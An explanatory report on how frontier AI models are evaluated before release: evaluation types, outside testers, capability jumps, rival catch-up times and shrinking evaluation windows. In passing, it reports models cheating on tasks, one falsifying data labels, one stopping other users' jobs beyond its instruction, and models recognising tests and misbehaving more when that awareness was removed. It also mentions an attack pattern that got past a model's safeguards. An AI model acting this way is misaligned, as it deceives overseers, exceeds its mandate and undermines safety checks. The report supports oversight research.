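# Competition between AI developers and the time left to evaluate sudden capability jumps

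## What happens between training a model and releasing it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before release, they test each new model for dangerous abilities, checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or automate AI research so fully that each advance speeds up the next. Testing takes days or weeks, and a company that waits may see a rival release first. Abilities also sometimes improve much faster than the test planners expected. How much these two problems matter depends on when in a model's development the tests happen and which decisions the company has yet to make when the results come in.

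### One model, from research to release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organisations. Anthropic described most of the steps leading to this release in the model's system card, the long report a developer publishes about a model's testing.

Work on a model starts with research on methods, which developers usually test on small models before they commit to an expensive training run. At this point evaluators have no new frontier model to test. Developers still have to decide whether to use the method at full scale, and outsiders rarely hear about that decision. Anthropic attributes the unusual gains of Mythos Preview to advances by its human researchers, and does not publish the details because they are sensitive.

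Initial training, or pretraining, comes next. The model learns from an enormous body of web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in training (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Tests on a checkpoint can still change whether and how training continues, and they give the first warning that a model is unusual. Early signs during Mythos Preview's training pointed to very strong general capabilities.

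Post-training follows pretraining. It shapes how the model behaves and can add abilities with little compute. Developers often keep several versions of the model at this stage, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets evaluators see what the model can do when it does not refuse. They can still change the model in response to tests during post-training.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can begin before post-training ends. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the April release, after a 24-hour review that the company had never required before. At this point the company decides which employees may use the model and with what permissions. Internal use also serves as a kind of test, and staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher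 asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job that other users were running. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to such incidents.

Besides releasing a model to everyone or withholding it, a developer can stage the release, giving the model to selected users first and to everyone else later, if at all. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic withheld it from general sale and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. In June Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with those safeguards lifted. It kept this arrangement in November, according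 to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A test just before launch can therefore still change who gets the model, when, and with which safeguards, though retraining is expensive by then.

After release, a developer can tighten safeguards or withdraw access, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute proposed further tests whenever a developer adds tools to a model or allows further training on it, and whenever outsiders find a way to get better performance from it.

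### Kinds of evaluation and what they need

The easiest tests to run are automated question sets, in which a second model grades the model's answers against rubrics written by experts. These tests can cover many subjects very quickly. But good answers about virology do not show that the model could help a novice make progress in a laboratory, and the AI Security Institute advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

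In long agent tasks, the model uses tools and a computer to work through a job in many steps. In a common cybersecurity format, it has to break into a target system and find a hidden piece of text. Evaluators need a realistic environment, a "harness" (the software that handles the model's tools, memory and retries) and a budget of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The harness and budget can change the score a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK test on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability.

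Evaluators spend much of their time on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training. They also have to check that high scores are real. The evaluation organisation METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. The first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 hours after people read through the runs and found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of them.

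In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen biology experts, who rated the model's usefulness for a catastrophic attack from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gives specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. No one gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert.

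Uplift studies test whether people do better with a model than without it. In one Anthropic study, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 working hours over three days to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 errors. With groups this small, the difference between the two models is suggestive at best, but the distance from the threshold is less likely to be due to chance.

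To test safeguards, evaluators leave the refusals, filters and monitors switched on and try to get past them. Before the release of GPT-5.5, for example, testers at the UK institute found a single attack pattern that got the model to give forbidden cybersecurity help on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness to apply the pattern automatically, as a determined attacker might.

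The times in the table are adapted from the AI Security Institute's estimates for light, standard and intensive testing. Those estimates predate February 2025, and agent tasks have since become larger and more expensive.

| Kind of evaluation | What it needs | Rough time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated question sets | Model access, graded questions | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checks and a report |
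| Long agent tasks | Harness, simulated systems, computing budget, people to read the runs | A few days if everything is ready; one to two weeks with elicitation tailored to the model |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists, a version without refusals | One to two weeks for a limited exercise; several weeks for a full one |
| Uplift studies | Participants, a comparison group, expert graders | Several weeks |
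| Tests of safeguards | The safeguards as users will meet them, skilled attackers | One to two weeks; several for a thorough assessment |

The slow tests also take so long that the model can change while they are running. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift studies on an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview and relied on automated scores to argue that the released version had comparable abilities. That inference is reasonable if the automated tests can still distinguish the two versions, but weaker if both score near the top.

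### Who does the testing

Company staff do most of the testing between training and release. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) that its own teams ran most of the evaluations, while outside testers contributed to its risk judgments and launch decision. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists three uses for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models: checking the company's work, trying different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the company lacks.

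METR, a nonprofit, focuses on how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could automate AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 learned that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove abilities or block the release. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

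Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute has built a large testing team since November 2023 and can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Companies mostly give evaluators access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on the companies' good side (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). For example, METR (2026) worked on Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of remote access, and Anthropic could review and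 edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, as Apollo Research noted in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some have started earlier. METR (2026), for example, recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model.

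An embedded evaluator would have continuing, employee-like access inside the developer. Frontier companies promised such access in September 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Closer access also does not settle what evaluators may publish. METR saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely.

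### Thresholds, and what a jump does to them

Each leading company has written a safety framework that ties test results to precautions. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the company first assesses whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If it has, the company applies the safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could help capable teams make new and far deadlier ones. A third threshold covers AI that would compress two years of AI progress into one. Cautious developers set the trigger for stronger safeguards below the truly dangerous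 level, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes considerable judgment. Mythos Preview beat top human performance on every task in Anthropic's older suite of automated research tests, so the suite could no longer show that the model fell short of the AI research threshold. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's experience of the model's mistakes, a survey of 18 employees, and the trend in capabilities. Outsiders who see the same evidence can disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

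A capability jump is an improvement well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. Where the data allow, the natural unit is months of ordinary progress:

jump in months = (observed score − score the trend predicted) ÷ points the trend gains per month

If scores have been rising by 2 points a month and a new model scores 10 points above that trend, the jump equals five months of progress at the earlier rate. Anthropic used a related measure for Mythos Preview. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score, fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Progress had sped up, but the amount was uncertain, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely.

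Tests can be too easy to show a model's limits even without a jump. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although it judged the model to be roughly on trend. A jump makes this problem worse because it leaves no time to prepare. Developers, institutes and governments reassess models at intervals, and a jump can use up the whole safety buffer between one assessment and the next. Safeguards designed for a weaker model may no longer suffice. Evaluators then need harder tasks and more human experts. The AI Security Institute reserves its slowest tier of testing, which takes several weeks, for cases that include significant jumps.

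Those weeks have to fit inside the evaluation window, the time an evaluator has with a model before a release or other decision. A developer with an unexpectedly strong model has a commercial reason to keep the window short, since rivals may soon catch up. Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days where they used to get weeks, while American companies raced to release new models. In September several company leaders called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Chan instead said the windows were short because the companies decide how much access to give and evaluators are in no position to insist on more.

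## How quickly does a new method reach the public?

An extra month of testing hurts a developer more if its rivals are one month behind than if they are a year behind. The harm also depends on how long the developer would have kept the model to itself anyway. For some models, developers and outside researchers have published enough dates to estimate both how far behind rivals were and how long the developer waited before release.

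### From a working model to its release

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train its later o1 models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. An early form of this work, known as Q*, reportedly existed by November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released the first of these models. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives both cases as examples of what a company's employees could know long before outsiders did.

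Both cases are history now, and the known gaps since then are shorter.

| Model or method | Starting point | End point | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (history) | Pretraining finished, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Method behind o1 (history) | Early form existed, November 2023 | First o1 models, 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's o3 (history) | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
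| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Selected organisations, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | Paying users, over the following days | Days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's observations on an early snapshot, 23 September 2026 | Release, November 2026 | Almost 7 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected partners, 30 September 2026 | General release, 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

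The gaps start at different points, so they do not prove that developers have become faster. GPT-4's seven months include all of its post-training, while Mythos Preview's 42 days begin when Anthropic's staff already had a usable model. The count for o1 starts with a method, and whatever OpenAI had in November 2023 was presumably much weaker than the model it released. The dates for Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) and GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement) cover only the time between release to selected users and release to everyone else, and leave out the time the companies' own staff had already been using the models.

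Companies also choose which dates to disclose. Anthropic gave the date of Mythos Preview's first internal use while describing a new precaution it had taken before that use. A company has less reason to publish this date if it rushed the model's release or kept the model internal for a long time.

Buck nevertheless thinks that companies now release most models fairly soon after training and testing them, and that OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. Buck guesses that, overall, an employee's private information is worth about as much as seeing what outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median estimate. This private information includes knowledge of safety practices and internal politics, so the guess is only a loose guide to how long models stay private. Outsiders can also learn about a model they cannot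 use, as they did from Anthropic's published test results for Mythos Preview.

### How soon rivals catch up

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released the first o1 models. Whether R1 had caught up depends on which o1 model it is compared with. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scored 139.3, above the 136.6 of o1-mini, one of the September models, but below the 142.7 of the full o1, which OpenAI released in December. In May 2025, five months after the full o1 came out, an updated R1 came within a point of it.

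Counting from November 2023, the reasoning method took about fourteen months to reach the public in downloadable form, and OpenAI kept it secret for ten of those months. Buck heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method, which would mean that even the leading developer misjudged its lead.

American rivals can catch up just as quickly. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the full o1 on Epoch AI's index after three and a half months, though the margin was within the uncertainty of the scores. By autumn 2026 some gaps had shrunk to weeks or days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored three points higher. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on 13 October. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google had not been that close to the frontier since February, so not every rival stays within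 weeks of the leader.

The most systematic measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI makes this comparison for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, makes it for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives dates for individual releases.

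| Source | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
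| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Five open-weight models on the day of release, 2024 to 2026 | 64 to 175 days |

Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure by averaging the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It used a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher central score, the average lag rises to six months.

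Under the stricter rule, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the closed frontier when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, a level the closed frontier had passed on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5.

The size of the gap gives a rough check on these averages. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024:

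8 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months

This is closer to the strict figure than the generous one. Anyone estimating when an open-weight model will fully match today's best closed model should probably plan on six or seven months, with four as an early warning.

Raschka used a different index and counted the days between a public closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. The lag was 130 days for R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. An open-weight model also falls further behind after its release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's averages include this extra lag, but Raschka's release-day figures do not.

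For Chinese models, Epoch AI counted scores within one index point as equal. The lag was longest, at fourteen months, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and that early stretch raises the seven-month average. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. On Epoch AI's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are largely measured on the same models. By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months ahead of the best American one.

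### Catching up on cybersecurity

Averages across many subjects can hide differences in the abilities that worry evaluators most. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks and also tested them on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

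Barry's estimate of six to seven months comes from a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also dates from mid-October, at least four weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public, so it is not evidence that the lag had grown since AISI measured it in July.

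In September, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete exploits by itself. It was not quite as strong as Mythos Preview, which scored 165 on the cybersecurity index, but anyone who could run the model now had access to an ability that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general sale. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a similar interval for a later pair of models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

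All these lags compare test scores, and a rival can match a score without having discovered the method behind it. Buck points out that developers of open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so their own methods may lag by more than their scores do. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so withholding that model may delay imitators too. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. This would also make the measured lag too short.

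### How often new models appear

In the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the co-chairs of a commission on AI policy count about eighteen frontier models from leading labs, roughly one every two weeks, during the commission's eight months of work, which ended in June 2026. The co-chairs do not list the models or define "frontier", and including small updates can inflate such a count considerably.

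OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between 13 November 2025 and 23 April 2026, an average of one every 40 days. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5 had in August, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.2 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The highest score of any publicly available model rose by about 6 points from Gemini 3 Pro in November to GPT-5.5 Pro in April. This was almost exactly the usual rate of 14 points a year, so the frequent releases delivered ordinary progress in smaller steps.

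Larger updates are less frequent, but each company still releases several a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. An evaluator who needs several weeks for a full assessment can keep up with one company at that rate, but would struggle to cover three or four.

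### Holding models back

Some recent models have taken longer to reach the public, or have not reached it at all. General users got Claude Fable 5, with its added safeguards, 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. In September OpenAI pulled its planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). The delay may have been short for at least one version, because Epoch AI had scores for a model called GPT-6.1 Sol by 23 October.

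Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) contrasted American labs that were slowing releases over security risks with Chinese labs that were pressing ahead. But the Chinese lab Z.ai also started cautiously, offering GLM-5.3 in mid-August only to selected security partners in controlled environments. About five weeks later, on 17 September, the American government's testing centre CAISI was already assessing it as an open-weight model.

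Published lags understate the distance between the best private model and the best public one when developers hold models back. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn of this, since they can only use dates and scores that companies make public. For example, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came a little over five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, but almost seven months after its first internal use.

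Buck expects the trend towards quick release to continue in the near term. It could reverse if one company pulled clearly ahead, for example because its models were speeding up its own research. A company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for internal work. Outsiders would then learn about new abilities later, at a time when AI was progressing faster each month.

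## How long do outside evaluators get?

Outside evaluators usually get between three days and four weeks with a new model before its release, judging by the figures that developers and evaluators have published. They have published no figures for many models. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (2026) collects statements about access from system cards and evaluators' reports. Chen had Claude Opus 4.6 compile the list, spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original documents. The entries for Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card, and METR confirms in its GPT-5 report that it got access four weeks before release. The other entries rely on Chen's quotations.

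Three rows in the table come from other sources. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives one week for Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the time for GPT-6 Astra, and METR's account of its own work gives the time for Claude Mythos 5.1. SecureBio, one of the evaluators, is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

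| Model and release | Evaluator | Disclosed time | What the time covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Access to a checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Start of red-teaming to release, inferred by Chen |
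| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Access until the evaluations ended |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until the evaluations ended |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the reported work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Evaluation work |
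| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | 1 week | Access |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Evaluation work; access began 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | Time to evaluate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluation work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Window with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
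| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Red-teaming window |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | First checkpoint came 12 days before release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Assessment of two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Remote access |
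| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are much higher than the rest, but they measure something different. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, so the seven months include recruitment time. The time any one expert had with the model is unknown. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave red-teamers a series of model snapshots starting in early March 2024, and their work continued until late June, after the May release.

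Some recent tests have no published duration. METR (2026) lists the model versions and documents it received from OpenAI for testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but doesn't say how long the testing took. OpenAI describes tests of GPT-6 Astra by AISI, SecureBio and the security company Irregular, but gives a duration only for Apollo Research's tests.

### What testers told reporters

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate models (summarised the same day in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester called the push reckless and thought that OpenAI should have been growing more cautious.

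The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They also said the company had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve further training on specialised data, only on older and weaker models. Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that automation had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

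OpenAI released o3 five days after the article appeared. METR had either 15 days or three weeks to work on o3 and o4-mini, depending on whose figure is right, which is at least twice as long as the week it had with GPT-4.5. So at least some outside testers had weeks, even if the Financial Times was right that others had only days. The six months for GPT-4 also probably covers much the same period as the seven months Chen counts from the start of recruitment, so comparing it with a few days of actual testing exaggerates the drop.

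Axios reported in July 2026 that outside evaluators' time had shrunk from weeks to days, but this is harder to check because the report names no models and gives no exact figures. The published figures from earlier that year are short, with three working days for AISI to test Opus 4.6 and eight days for SecureBio to test GPT-5.5. But AISI's two earlier windows in the table were only about a week long, so its figures do not show a fall from weeks to days.

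### Access and working time

An evaluator who gets access seven days before a launch may have far fewer than seven days to work, as Chen warns. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August:

28 days of access = 22 days until preliminary results + 6 days until release

An outside evaluator's finding can change a release only if the developer has time to act on it. METR had six days to test o1-preview, and OpenAI released the model three days after the evaluations ended.

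Weekends shorten the window further. AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday, five working days later. Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice".

The number of days is also a poor measure of the amount of work. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 over several weeks, a much larger effort than most nonprofits could staff. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its tests are not independent in the way METR's are.

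### Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days before launch day. According to Chen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the gap between these dates.

Apollo was testing the model's alignment, or whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test, as GPT-5.5 later did, so Apollo decided it could not learn much more without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a public summary stating that the tests should not count as evidence for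 or against the model's alignment.

A longer window would have helped only if it had let Apollo build tests that the model did not recognise, or find out how much the suspicion mattered. An extra week may not have been enough. Still, Apollo said it stopped because of the time needed, and Anthropic released the model without the assessment.

AISI finished its tests in three working days by examining a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 did, in 2.3% of AISI's interactions against 11.0%. But it was better at identifying which of two conversations was an evaluation, answering correctly 80% of the time against 72% for Opus 4.5. AISI cautioned that it had tried only a few scenarios and that the model might behave differently in real use.

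Anthropic's own evaluators also worked "under time pressure", and they used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could use that access to distort the measurements. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams on tight schedules might accept code changes they do not fully understand.

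Seven months later, Apollo had even less time with GPT-6 Astra, only three days, but this time it reported results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI reports that, given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo could complete tens of thousands of runs in three days, but it still could not tell whether Astra would behave as well outside a test.

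### What else limits a window

Evaluators cannot always use the model at full speed. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap, which rules out large tests. Apollo had three days with Astra, but had high-throughput access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them.

Money is also a constraint. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that building a harder cybersecurity test responsibly would mean buying information about unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. METR works without pay, but companies give it access and tokens, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

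Outside evaluators may also test a different version of the model than the public gets. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. AISI later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model. A former OpenAI technical employee criticised this practice in the Financial Times article, and OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

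Longer windows can widen the gap between the version evaluators test and the final version. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, the period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator who starts early may therefore need a second, shorter round of testing on the final version.

Some evaluators can send prompts and read answers but cannot see the model's reasoning. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. METR did see GPT-5's reasoning, and according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

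Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need more than visible reasoning. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Evaluators who can only prompt a model and read its output could not run this experiment however long they had. Apollo wants outsiders to get further training access, the model's internal activations, and any other access the company's own evaluators relied on.

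Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside evaluators limited access to a model's internals after a significant capability jump and full access after a step change. Deeper access raises the risk that trade secrets or ways around the safeguards will leak, but they think controlled connections, on-site work and legal agreements can probably contain that risk.

Restrictions on publishing affect what outsiders learn from the time evaluators get. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both reports. METR had an informal understanding that the GPT-5.6 Sol review would only check for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public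 not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR otherwise had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. But it could not robustly estimate the model's time horizon because the model cheated so often. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

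### Have windows become shorter?

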